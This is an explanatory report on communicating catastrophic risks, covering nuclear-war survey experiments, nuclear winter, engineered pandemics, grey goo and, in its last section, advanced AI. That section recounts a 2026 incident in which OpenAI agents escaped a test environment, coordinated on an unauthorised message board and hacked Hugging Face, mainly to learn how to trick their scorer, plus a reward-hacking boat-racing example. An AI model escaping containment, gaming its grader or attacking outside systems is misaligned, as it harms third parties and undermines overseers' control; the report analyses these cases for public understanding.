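After answering these questions, the same 750 people in each country looked for one minute at two infographics about a 2022 study of famine after nuclear war. In that study's worst case, a war using all deployed American and Russian warheads could starve about five billion people within three years. Ingram told participants that scientists disputed the scale of the effect. The other 750 people in each country skipped all this.

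Both groups then read two fictional news reports set in July 2023. In the first, Ukraine fires 40 missiles deep into Russia. In the second, Russia retaliates by detonating three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, killing at least 15,000 people. Participants said how much they would support each of five responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

| Group | Supported a nuclear strike, no infographics | Supported a nuclear strike, infographics | Difference |
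|---|---|---|---|
| US, everyone | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | −3.6 points |
| UK, everyone | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | −2.9 points |
| US Democratic voters | 96 (24.6%) | 66 (15.8%) | −8.8 points |
| UK Conservative voters | 38 (33.3%) | 27 (22.3%) | −11.0 points |

Ingram emphasises the last two rows, which cover voters for the parties then in government. Among these voters, support for a nuclear strike was about a third lower in those who had seen the infographics. For the two countries as a whole, he gives relative falls of 16% and 13%. Even without the infographics, most people in both countries opposed a strike or were neutral about it. Far more people backed strict global sanctions than a strike (84% in the UK and 78% in the US backed sanctions).

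He also describes the results as statistically significant at the 95% level, but neither country's results reach that level alone. By a standard test, if the infographics had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear about 8% of the time in the US and 15% in the UK. Pooling the two countries gives a fall from 21.0% to 17.7%, which chance would produce only about 2% of the time. That is reasonable evidence for a small effect, between less than one percentage point and about six.

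The party results are less reliable. Among Democrats, 30 fewer people supported a strike in the group that saw the infographics, but in the whole American sample only 27 fewer did, so support among other Americans was slightly higher in that group. The Conservative figures come from fewer than 125 people in each group. Comparing many subgroups also makes a striking gap more likely to appear by chance.

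It is hard to say what changed people's minds. The infographics included deaths from the explosions as well as from famine, and the people who saw them had just spent time estimating how nuclear war kills. Either could have lowered support for a strike without anyone learning about nuclear winter. But both groups also read news reports warning that a limited nuclear exchange could easily escalate, which may have reduced the difference between them. A better comparison would show the second group an infographic of the same length about blast and radiation only, and would ask both groups again a month later. Ingram's report had not been peer reviewed.

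World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* describes two American survey experiments in which vivid information about the effects of a nuclear attack made people less willing to support one. People were more likely to support an attack if the president made the decision than if they made it themselves. World BEYOND War campaigns against war and has an interest in this result, but it is in the same direction as Ingram's.

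Little good research exists to set beside these experiments. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) screened 18,505 search results and found 256 relevant articles published since 1987, most from around the end of the Cold War or after 2020. Only 22% of the articles reported samples representative of the general population, and researchers preregistered only four of the studies (publicly fixed their plans before collecting data). The works most often cited together formed two clusters, an older one largely about fear of nuclear war, often among children and teenagers, and a newer one about public support for nuclear policies and for using the weapons. Neither focused on whether people knew what a nuclear war would do.

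### From mass death to extinction

Even a well-informed audience will run into a disagreement among scientists about how nuclear war would affect the climate. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes how the US National Academies split the question into six linked parts: how countries would use the weapons, what fires would follow, how much smoke would rise, how the climate would respond, what would happen to ecosystems, and how human societies would cope. Researchers largely agree that the Earth would cool substantially if a great deal of soot reached the upper atmosphere, above the weather that normally washes it out, but they disagree about how much soot would get that high.

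The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) concludes that uncertainty is greatest near the start of the chain of effects, about fires and emissions, and near its end, about ecosystems and society. Uncertainty also accumulates along the chain, because an error in the estimate of smoke carries over into the estimates of temperature, harvests and deaths.

Ross attributes much of the disagreement to where scientists work. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally expected severe cooling, while researchers at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have doubted it. The split goes back to the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could doom the attacker through its effect on the climate. Edward Teller, a physicist at one of those laboratories, answered that nobody could be sure what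 the effect would be. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in playing down a danger that would make their weapons less usable. He may be right, but we can't infer from that interest how high the smoke would rise.

For more direct evidence on that question, Ingram cites Canadian wildfires in 2017 whose smoke rose as high as 23 kilometres and stayed in the stratosphere for more than eight months. The fires showed that sunlight can heat dark smoke and lift it that high, but not how much soot a modern city would produce. Researchers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory concluded in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan would probably not cause a global winter.

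The famine studies don't show that nuclear war would cause human extinction. Five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive. Ingram notes that the war would threaten their survival too in the longer term, but whether they died would depend on food stocks, fishing, farming in warmer regions, trade and whether governments still functioned. One scientist can accept the worst estimates of famine and still think that humanity would survive, while another may think the estimates far too high and still regard nuclear war as the worst disaster in history. Neither view contradicts a speaker who says that the war could kill billions, but both scientists might well object to one who says that it would kill everyone.

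The United Nations has set up its own scientific panel, which should publish its findings in 2027.

### From a known pandemic to an engineered one

Respondents in one small survey barely distinguished engineered pandemics from natural ones. For *Existential Risks: Who knows? Who cares?*, an undergraduate project at the University of York, Gaskell (2022) asked 150 people to rank eleven risks. On a scale where 1 is the most worrying, natural pandemics had an average rank of 5.15 and engineered ones 5.47. Gaskell compared the rankings with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000 from a natural pandemic and 1 in 30 from an engineered one. Respondents worried slightly less about the kind of pandemic that Ord considers more than 300 times as likely to cause such a catastrophe.

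Ord's odds are one person's rough judgement, and these respondents, whose average age was under 30, don't represent any country's public. Gaskell also didn't ask why they ranked the risks as they did. Some may have thought hard about the difference and disagreed with Ord, while others may have pictured the same masks and hospital wards for both and ranked the one they had lived through higher.

A speaker can make the difference clear by starting with COVID-19 and changing one element at a time, so listeners know which part is new.

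1. **The place where it starts.** The virus is the same and so is the illness, but the first person to catch it works in a laboratory and carries it home. People know this idea from the argument over the origin of COVID-19. The speaker should say straight away that the example works whoever is right about that, because otherwise listeners may spend the rest of the talk on the argument.
2. **The virus.** Researchers have altered it before it escapes. They meant no harm and may have wanted to prevent a pandemic. Listeners now have a pathogen that people made more dangerous, and an accident that nobody intended.
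3. **The death rate.** The disease spreads as easily as COVID-19 but kills a much larger share of those who catch it. At this point people's memories start to mislead them. In 2020 most nurses, lorry drivers and power engineers kept working. If many of them died or were too frightened to leave home, people might also die because hospitals, food deliveries and electricity failed.
4. **The motive.** Someone makes the pathogen and releases it on purpose. Governments deter a nuclear attack by threatening to strike back, but that threat may mean nothing to a person who wants everyone to die, or whom nobody can identify.

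Listeners can object to one step without rejecting the others. A person who accepts that laboratories have accidents but doubts that anyone would want to kill billions can say so at the fourth step, and still has reason to care about laboratory safety. With only an abstract definition of "engineered pandemic", they would have to accept or reject the whole idea. The four steps end in a global catastrophe. To explain how it could lead to extinction, the speaker would also have to explain why no remote island or isolated community would survive.

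Mirror life is harder to explain by comparison with diseases people remember, because it would not be an altered form of any of them. The term refers to hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. A speaker would have to explain how these organisms differ from all known life before saying why they might be dangerous.

Extra details can mislead people by making a story seem more likely, as in the conjunction fallacy that YouGov found in its polling. Yudkowsky describes an experiment from the early 1980s in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland, and gave significantly higher odds. In another study he reviews, students due to travel to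 Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for insurance on the entire trip.

The arithmetic also runs against people's intuitions when there are many possibilities. Suppose a story has seven independent steps and each has a 90% chance of happening. The chance of the whole story is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48,

or slightly less than even. Now suppose there are seven separate dangers, each with only a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of them strikes is

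1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52,

or slightly more than even. People tend to guess too high in the first case and too low in the second. After taking an audience through one route to an engineered pandemic, then, a speaker should add that this exact sequence is unlikely and that the worry comes from the number of other routes. Otherwise, a listener who spots one weak step may decide that the whole danger has gone away.

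### Finding out what people already think

All of this relies on guesses about what an audience already believes. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed a way to check such guesses and described it in *Risk Communication* (2002). Their method assumes that people fit new information into a **mental model**, the picture they already have of how something works. When the group studied radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, they found that some people thought it would contaminate a house permanently, as they imagined nuclear waste would. In fact, radon decays within days, and ventilation can clear it. A leaflet that only warned these people about cancer might have convinced them that testing their homes was pointless.

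The first of the method's five steps is an **expert diagram**, in which specialists draw the relevant causes and effects and join them with arrows. Nuclear winter is a good example because the National Academies have already done much of this step. The arrows would run from targets to fires, smoke, sunlight, crops and hunger, with side branches for anything people could do to change the outcome, such as storing food or choosing targets outside cities. The diagram should mark where experts disagree and leave out whatever makes no difference to the audience's decisions. A voter judging a candidate's position on nuclear retaliation needs to know that smoke can block sunlight, but not the size of the particles.

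The next step is **open interviews**, often with only a couple of dozen people. The interviewer starts with something like "Tell me what you think would happen after a nuclear war" and then asks only about what the person mentions, because asking about smoke too early would suggest the idea. One person might say that South America would be safe because the radiation wouldn't reach it. Another might say that radiation would make the whole planet uninhabitable. Comparing these answers with the diagram shows that both people overlooked smoke and food, but the first expects too little harm far from the war, and the second expects extinction from the wrong cause.

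Researchers use interviews to find out which beliefs people hold, then a **survey** to measure how common each one is. They turn what people said into statements, keeping as close as possible to the original words, and ask a large sample to agree or disagree. One statement might be, "If no bombs fell within a thousand miles of me, I would have enough to eat." Ingram's question about causes of death would also fit well in such a survey. Kause and colleagues recommend much the same order for research on nuclear weapons, with open-ended studies first to find the range of responses and larger surveys afterwards to test hypotheses. If experts write the questionnaire without the interviews, they can miss a misconception that none of them had thought of.

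The **draft** deals with the gaps and errors that are both common and important. If the survey found that most people expected radiation to be the main killer far from the war, it might say:

A nuclear war would set cities on fire. Smoke from the fires could rise above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out, and block some of the sunlight for years. Harvests could then fail in countries that had no part in the war. Scientists agree that enough smoke at that height would cool the Earth, but they disagree about how much would get there.

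The draft leaves out extinction, because readers need to understand the famine before they can judge whether anyone would survive it.

The last step is to test the draft. Researchers ask some people to read it aloud and say what they are thinking as they go, which shows where they stumble or misread. They also give it to a larger group and compare that group's answers with those of people who haven't read it. Specialists check each new version, since simpler wording can introduce mistakes. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* gives a good reason to do this before publication: a misleading message is nearly impossible to withdraw once people have seen it.

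The most useful test questions describe a case that the draft didn't mention. Researchers could ask what might happen to a family in Nigeria after a war between India and Pakistan. A reader who has only learned the phrase "nuclear winter" may answer that the family is too far away to suffer. A reader who has understood the explanation will ask how much smoke the fires produced and where the family's food comes from.

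## What happened when the dangers of nanotechnology were explained to the public?

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, which is measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that a future form of it might destroy all life on Earth. By 2004 he was trying to calm the fear he had started, though surveys from those years suggest that most people never had this fear.

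### One name for two technologies

Shops already sell sunscreens, stain-resistant clothes and tennis rackets made with nanotechnology. These products contain **nanomaterials**, which have parts far too small to see. Manufacturers use them because a substance can behave very differently at that scale. For the same reason, some nanomaterials might be harmful to breathe in or bad for the environment, but the ones in these products can't make copies of themselves.

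**Molecular manufacturing** is the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable machines, which nobody has built. Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" for this idea in *Engines of Creation*, but the word spread to many fields that had little to do with it. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that efforts to dissociate those fields from his doomsday scenario had led to false denials of the original idea. According to a book review on the website Fourmilab, he eventually gave up the word and wrote about "atomically precise manufacturing" instead.

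The word "nanotechnology" also covers the particles in some sunscreens, which makes the risk harder to explain. People who hear that nanotechnology could end humanity may think of sunscreen and either dismiss the warning or stop buying sunscreen.

### How grey goo was supposed to happen

**Grey goo** is the scenario in which self-replicating molecular machines consume the living world. It starts with a machine about the size of a bacterium that can copy itself using molecules from its surroundings. According to University of Toronto Magazine, the machines Drexler imagined run on sunlight, drift on the wind and feed on chemicals found in nature, so they don't need people to supply them. If one got loose, it would make a copy, then both would make copies, and the machines would keep multiplying until they had turned plants and animals into more machines.

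Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle quote Drexler's figures in their technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). A replicator made of a billion atoms, putting a million atoms in place every second, would copy itself in 1,000 seconds. That is about 17 minutes, roughly what a bacterium needs in good conditions. In ten hours the first machine would make only 36 copies, but the copies would be copying themselves too, so the total would double 36 times:

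2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

If the atoms are carbon, 69 billion of these machines would weigh about 1.4 milligrams, far less than a grain of rice. Their weight becomes alarming only after many more doublings.

| Time since the first machine | Doublings | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours 20 minutes | 66 | 1.5 tonnes |
| 38 hours 20 minutes | 138 | More than the Earth |

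Nearly all the growth comes at the end, so people might not notice the danger until very late. But the last row of the table is impossible, because the machines would run out of material first. Bacteria can double about as quickly, yet they haven't covered the Earth, because they run short of food or something eats them. The arithmetic shows only how fast replicators would spread if nothing stopped them.

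Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's warning that artificial plants with inedible leaves could crowd out real ones, and that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The computer scientist Nick Szabo objects in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* that no bacterium is self-sufficient, since each depends on the food web around it. The simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly. He suspects that a machine able to live on anything would also have to copy itself slowly. If each copy took a month, the 138 doublings in the table would take eleven and a half years.

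The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley doubted that the machines could work. He argued that their "fingers" would be made of atoms too, so they would be too bulky to handle single atoms and would probably stick to them. Drexler replied that living cells already assemble molecules without fingers.

Even if replicators are possible, engineers could do a lot to prevent an accident. Bostrom suggested making the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in the wild, keeping them in sealed containers, or designing them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. Freitas and Merkle also suggested machines that act only on instructions broadcast from outside. In a 2002 list of sudden ways humanity might go extinct, which he offered as a starting point for discussion, Bostrom therefore ranked accidental grey goo sixth. But he ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first,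 ahead of nuclear war. He thought a destructive replicator would be easier to build than a defence against it, and that its makers wouldn't need rare isotopes or large factories that inspectors could find.

### How the story spread

Drexler later said he included the worst case in his book because he feared people would be too taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, to think about the risks. In April 2000 Joy's essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned the readers of *Wired* magazine about nanotechnology. In Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* (2002), swarms of tiny flying robots infect people. In 2003 British newspapers reported that the Prince of Wales was worried about grey goo, and the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology.

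In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", to draw attention away from runaway machines. They argued that a factory could build things molecule by molecule without any of its machines copying themselves, and that such a factory would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of replicators. Nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering required for a runaway replicator. The press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), called this kind of manufacturing "inherently safe", though it also said that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators.

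Phoenix and Drexler's argument is stronger against accidents than against attacks, because a manufacturer gains nothing from building a machine that eats forests, but someone who wants to destroy a country might. Drexler still thought molecular manufacturing was dangerous, mainly because of what people might choose to do with it. Newspapers had trouble reporting both parts of this position. He complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* reported him as saying there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, warning that people could use it to make powerful weapons.

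Looking back, Drexler still thought it would have been irresponsible to leave out the risks. But he would have chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo", such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also have begun earlier to describe the technology as a desktop factory with a fan and small rubber feet, which people could hardly imagine swarming. Both ideas are sensible, but he was guessing about their effect.

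### What the public took in

Drexler believed that swarms of "nanobugs" had come to dominate the popular idea of advanced nanotechnology. Surveys from the time give this little support. Flagg (2005), in *Nanotechnology and the Public*, reviewed 20 studies for a network of American science museums. Fewer than half of adults in the US, Canada and the UK had heard of nanotechnology, and at most about a fifth could define it at all. In one survey, 42% of Americans said they were at least somewhat familiar with it after hearing a definition, compared with 83% for stem cell research. Some people questioned for a museum exhibit thought "nano" was "an acronym, a Spanish word, or a term for grandmother".

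Flagg also looked for effects of popular fiction and found that no research had yet shown any. *Prey* may still have frightened its readers. But much of the grey goo scare seems to have taken place among scientists, journalists and campaigners, while most of the public weren't scared because they didn't know the word.

People who had heard of nanotechnology didn't necessarily know much about it. In 2004 the political scientist Michael Cobb and his colleague Jane Macoubrie asked a representative sample of 1,536 Americans three true-or-false questions. On average, respondents got one right, compared with one and a half expected from guessing, though people who said they didn't know brought the average down. Yet the Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) presented the same survey as evidence of "a remarkably accurate understanding" of the benefits and drawbacks.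 Drexler had founded the institute, which had been promoting nanotechnology for years. People can hope for better medicine and worry about side effects, as many experts do, without knowing how the technology works.

The public's worries were mostly about privacy and health. Macoubrie gave members of 12 focus groups four or five pages to read before their discussions. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Public Attitudes* (2005), participants welcomed possible life-saving uses but worried that too little research had been done on long-term effects on health and the environment. Survey questions also steered people towards such concerns. One widely used introduction described nanotechnology as a route to very small computers and better materials, which was unlikely to make anyone think of replicators.

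In Britain, the Royal Society's working group commissioned a poll of about 1,000 adults. Among the minority who could say what nanotechnology was, 68% thought it would make things better, according to Times Higher Education's *UK public opinion survey reveals nanotechnology's small profile*. One member of the group found this a little surprising. The result would be very odd if most people had first heard of nanotechnology through grey goo.

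Public awareness of nanotechnology stayed low for years. In 2007, 42% of American adults had heard nothing about it, according to a poll reported in EPA's *Public Involvement Network News*. Only 4% of this group thought the risks would outweigh the benefits, but after hearing a short statement of the risks and benefits, 31% did. In another poll, by Peter D. Hart Research Associates, almost half of American adults had heard nothing about nanotechnology. These figures are old, and recent polls on what might end humanity can't show whether people have learned more since, because they didn't list nanotechnology.

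### Balanced information and divided opinion

People who said they knew about nanotechnology usually liked it. Some researchers concluded that everyone else would also like it as they learned more. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) tested this prediction with about 1,850 American adults in December 2006.

The team first measured people's values on two scales. One ran from individualists, who favour markets and private choice, to communitarians, who distrust the pursuit of self-interest. The other ran from hierarchs, who are comfortable with social rank and authority, to egalitarians, who object to inequality. About 1,500 people then read two sentences defining nanotechnology. A separately assigned group of about 350 read the same sentences plus a paragraph of possible benefits and a paragraph of possible risks. The benefits included stain-resistant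 clothing, new treatments and cheaper energy. The risks were harm from breathing in nanomaterials, damage to the environment, and invisible monitoring devices. Neither paragraph mentioned self-replication.

Everyone answered the same question on a four-point scale, from 1 (the risks would greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits would greatly outweigh the risks).

| Group | Average with definition only | Average with benefits and risks | Difference |
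|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

The overall average hardly differed, but people with different values had reacted in opposite ways to the same text. Kahan's team calls this **cultural cognition**, the tendency to judge dangers in ways that fit one's values. An individualist who admires business may more readily accept that its products are safe, while an egalitarian who blames business for inequality may more readily accept that they are harmful.

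The effect was small, with the last two groups in the table each shifting by about a twentieth of the scale. Only about 350 people read the longer text, so some of these groups may have had fewer than a hundred readers. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a statistically significant result in the predicted direction. Even with these tests, the split between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the lenient 10% level, while the split between individualists and communitarians was significant at the usual 5%.

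Their argument about familiarity is more convincing. Among people who had read only the definition, 81% of those familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about guns, mad cow disease, nuclear power, pornography and gay marriage. Reading about nanotechnology can't have caused that, so they were probably people who worried less in general and were also more willing to learn about a new technology. The Wilson Center's *Public Awareness of Nano Grows* also found that men under 50, graduates and people with higher incomes were more likely to have heard of it.

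The final version of the study, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), found no support for the idea that familiarity with nanotechnology leads people to approve of it. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, the team's summary, says commentators who believe this have confused cause and effect. They probably have, but the experiment can't rule out that learning changes minds, because reading two paragraphs in a ten-minute survey is very different from following the subject for a year.

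In the 2007 poll, however, people who had heard nothing about nanotechnology shifted sharply towards seeing more risk. Kahan's team had criticised earlier polls of this type because people asked the same question twice may change their answer to seem open-minded. The answer options may affect the results even more. The team's own experiment offered no middle option, and 40% of people unfamiliar with nanotechnology already thought the risks would outweigh the benefits after reading only the neutral definition.

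In a national survey by Cobb and colleagues about using nanotechnology for medicine and physical enhancement, telling people about risks as well as benefits raised support among those who had heard of nanotechnology and lowered it only slightly among those who hadn't, according to NC State. This differs from Kahan's result but doesn't refute it, because the survey covered different uses. Still, it means we can't safely assume that a balanced account of any new technology will divide people in the same way.

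### Who speaks, and what they mention first

Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, summarise two further experiments. In one, the researchers attributed arguments about nanotechnology to fictional experts. People tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever position that expert took. When people saw experts with values like their own on both sides, their views moved closer together.

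In the other, the researchers varied which use of nanotechnology they put first. Starting with consumer goods made individualists more favourable to nanotechnology and egalitarians less so, while starting with pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. A business selling devices to clean up the environment didn't appeal to everyone, although the researchers had hoped it would. Presenting nanotechnology as a remedy for arsenic in drinking water or for biological attacks made people think nanotechnology itself was riskier. The researchers' explanation is that people transferred their anxiety about arsenic or an attack to the technology meant to help.

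Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology could become as divisive as nuclear power. They also wanted to protect its development, which they thought a public quarrel might stifle. The experiments showed how information could divide opinion, but most people may never have received much of it.

### Explaining the risk today

A speaker who wants to explain the danger to non-specialists now could say something like this:

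Most of what people call nanotechnology is very fine material, such as the particles in some sunscreens. Some of it might be bad for your lungs, but it can't copy itself. A few engineers have proposed a factory the size of a desktop printer that would build things molecule by molecule. Nobody has built one, and some scientists doubt that anybody can. If it worked, people might use it to make new weapons quickly and in secret, and rival countries might race to do so. "Grey goo" refers to tiny machines that would copy themselves and eat the living world. The factory wouldn't need machines like that, so they are unlikely to appear by accident. Someone might try to make them on purpose, but nobody knows whether they could survive outdoors, let alone spread faster than bacteria.

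Each step of this explanation includes how much is known, because a single warning that "the risk is speculative" would apply to both sunscreen and grey goo. It begins with the material people may own, so that they can set it aside. It names grey goo because some listeners will have read about it in a novel, but only after describing the factory, which is closer to what Drexler eventually proposed. No one has tested whether that order works better. A speaker could check by asking listeners afterwards whether sunscreen could turn into grey goo, and why a factory might be dangerous even if nothing in it copies itself.

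Some of these lessons should apply to other unfamiliar technologies. Enthusiasts who learn about a technology early are a poor guide to what everyone else will think of it. It also seems wise to let people hear from experts with different values, though the evidence for this comes from a single experiment with fictional experts. Drexler's advice about names deserves less weight, because the surveys show little sign that the name frightened the public.

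Other parts of the story may not recur with different technologies. Most people had no direct experience of molecular manufacturing, and no accident put it in the news. People will have more to judge a technology by than two paragraphs in a survey if millions of them use it every day or if it causes a disaster. Phoenix and Drexler could also reassure people by pointing to a design without self-replication, which nobody can do for an engineered virus because a virus spreads by getting its host's cells to copy it.

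## How can the danger from advanced AI be explained to someone with no background?

Most people have heard of AI and many have used it, so unlike molecular manufacturing it needs no introduction. The danger does need one, because neither a chatbot nor a film robot looks much like what researchers fear. Their main worry is that people could lose control of a **superintelligence**, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The argument has four steps:

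1. Companies train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so nobody directly chooses the systems' aims.
2. A capable system can act through computers, money and people.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more access, and harder to reach if someone stops the work.
4. People may be unable to correct a system that plans better than they do.

The philosopher Toby Ord set out a version of this argument in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, a forum post that reproduces the chapter, warns that missing a single piece of the argument can lead to wildly different conclusions. For example, someone who misses only the third step may picture a superintelligence as a very good calculator that does nothing until it is given a sum.

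### What people already picture

Most people don't think of robots first when they think of AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes a British study from before ChatGPT in which a quarter of people associated AI mainly with robots. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected people's own metaphors for AI, and only 8% were about a robot. Others compared AI to a calculator, a painter or a child who is still learning.

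Films matter more when the conversation turns to the danger from AI. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcast host Wiblin that a notable share of the answers people wrote in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Journalists make this connection too. An Associated Press report on a hacking incident in July 2026, quoted by the writer Cal Newport, reminded readers that James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, "did warn us".

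Some sceptics think the fear of AI comes from fiction. Two speakers whose arguments appear in *Why They Disagree* (2025) held that a century of robot stories had taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step. They may be right about the imagery, but a danger that appears in films can also be real. Films also don't seem to have convinced many people, since fewer than one in ten Britons named AI when pollsters asked in 2024 what might cause extinction.

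Machines in films are usually conscious and hostile, but a German survey suggests that people find both traits less likely than a loss of control. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) compared the views of 1,100 members of the public with those of 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. The figures are average ratings on a scale from −100 ("will not happen") to +100 ("will happen"), not shares of people.

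| Within ten years, AI… | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | +45.7 | +56.5 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | −24.2 |
| has its own consciousness | −10.7 | −51.7 |
| considers humans as a threat | −11.6 | −46.7 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 |

So at least some people can imagine losing control of AI without imagining it becoming an enemy. The experts were far more doubtful about everything except jobs. But only about 25 experts rated each statement, and the team found many of these experts through its own contacts.

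Snap ratings also don't tell us much about what people would think on reflection. The German public rated AI destroying humanity as no worse than AI making people lonely, and slightly less bad than AI supervising their private lives. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings captured emotional reactions more than considered judgements.

According to polls reviewed for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), most people don't believe that today's AI has experiences, but they don't rule it out for the future. A speaker can skip the question of whether AI has experiences, because none of the four steps depends on the answer.

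Many worries about AI concern everyday life. In YouGov's interviews with people in the UK, 32% mentioned fraud, deepfakes and other harmful uses. According to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, 57% of the public expect AI to cause widespread unemployment. American participants in the research for *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) named 86 distinct fears, including AI that imitates a loved one's voice.

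People can also mean different things by "AI". Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* surveyed 500 US adults in October 2025, asking whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and then what they had been thinking of when they answered. People who had thought about their own daily lives gave almost the opposite answers from people who had thought about society. A speaker could begin by asking listeners what they picture when they hear "AI".

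### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI models could break into software. It had loosened the safeguards that normally block hacking and relied on an isolated test environment to keep the models off the internet. The models ran as **agents**, which means they could carry out long series of actions on a computer instead of only answering questions. They found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

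Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible and called the incident "unprecedented" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

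According to early reports, the agents broke in to find the answers to their test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that their most common reason was instead to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Most of the agents already had the right answers through cheating but expected the scorer to reject them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The scorer would have accepted those answers, so the break-in gained the agents nothing.

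Experts disagree about whether OpenAI's agents went "rogue" when they broke into Hugging Face. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that they didn't, because OpenAI set a task and the system cheated to complete it. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, another professor, Oli Buckley, compares them to a dog whose owner asks it to fetch a ball and leaves the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there.

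In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom accepts Buckley's facts but finds his conclusion misleading. People who warn about AI have long used the example of a system told to make paperclips that pursues this goal so relentlessly that it turns the whole world into paperclips. By Buckley's definition, that system wouldn't have gone rogue either. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* makes a similar argument.

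A speaker doesn't have to settle the meaning of the word. Both sides could accept the sentence "Nobody told the agents to break into another company, but they did it to try to pass a test." Colourful retellings are riskier. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, criticised a podcaster who had described the agents as three successive "AI civilisations". That description may well lead listeners to picture a film again.

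The incident is good evidence that existing AI systems can do harm nobody intended, and that a leading company failed to contain them. It is much weaker evidence that AI could take over the world. The known damage was limited, and OpenAI had explicitly prompted the model to use advanced hacking methods, according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, according to Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, so the incident doesn't show how the ChatGPT people use at home would behave. The agents were also trying to cheat on a test, which is very different from seeking power over people.

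Some people suspect the incident was a publicity stunt. Buckley points out that AI companies have an interest in showing how capable their models are. But Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI came forward, and outside investigators have since analysed about 1,300 records of what the agents did, though OpenAI supplied the records.

### Step 1: nobody directly chooses the aims

A speaker might explain the first step like this:

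A company builds a modern AI system by giving it tasks, scoring the results and repeatedly adjusting it so that it scores higher. Nobody writes out the rules the system follows. This process produces a system that scores well, which may not be the system the company had in mind.

OpenAI describes a harmless example from about ten years ago, in which researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to go round in circles hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. People are unlikely to think it did this out of malice.

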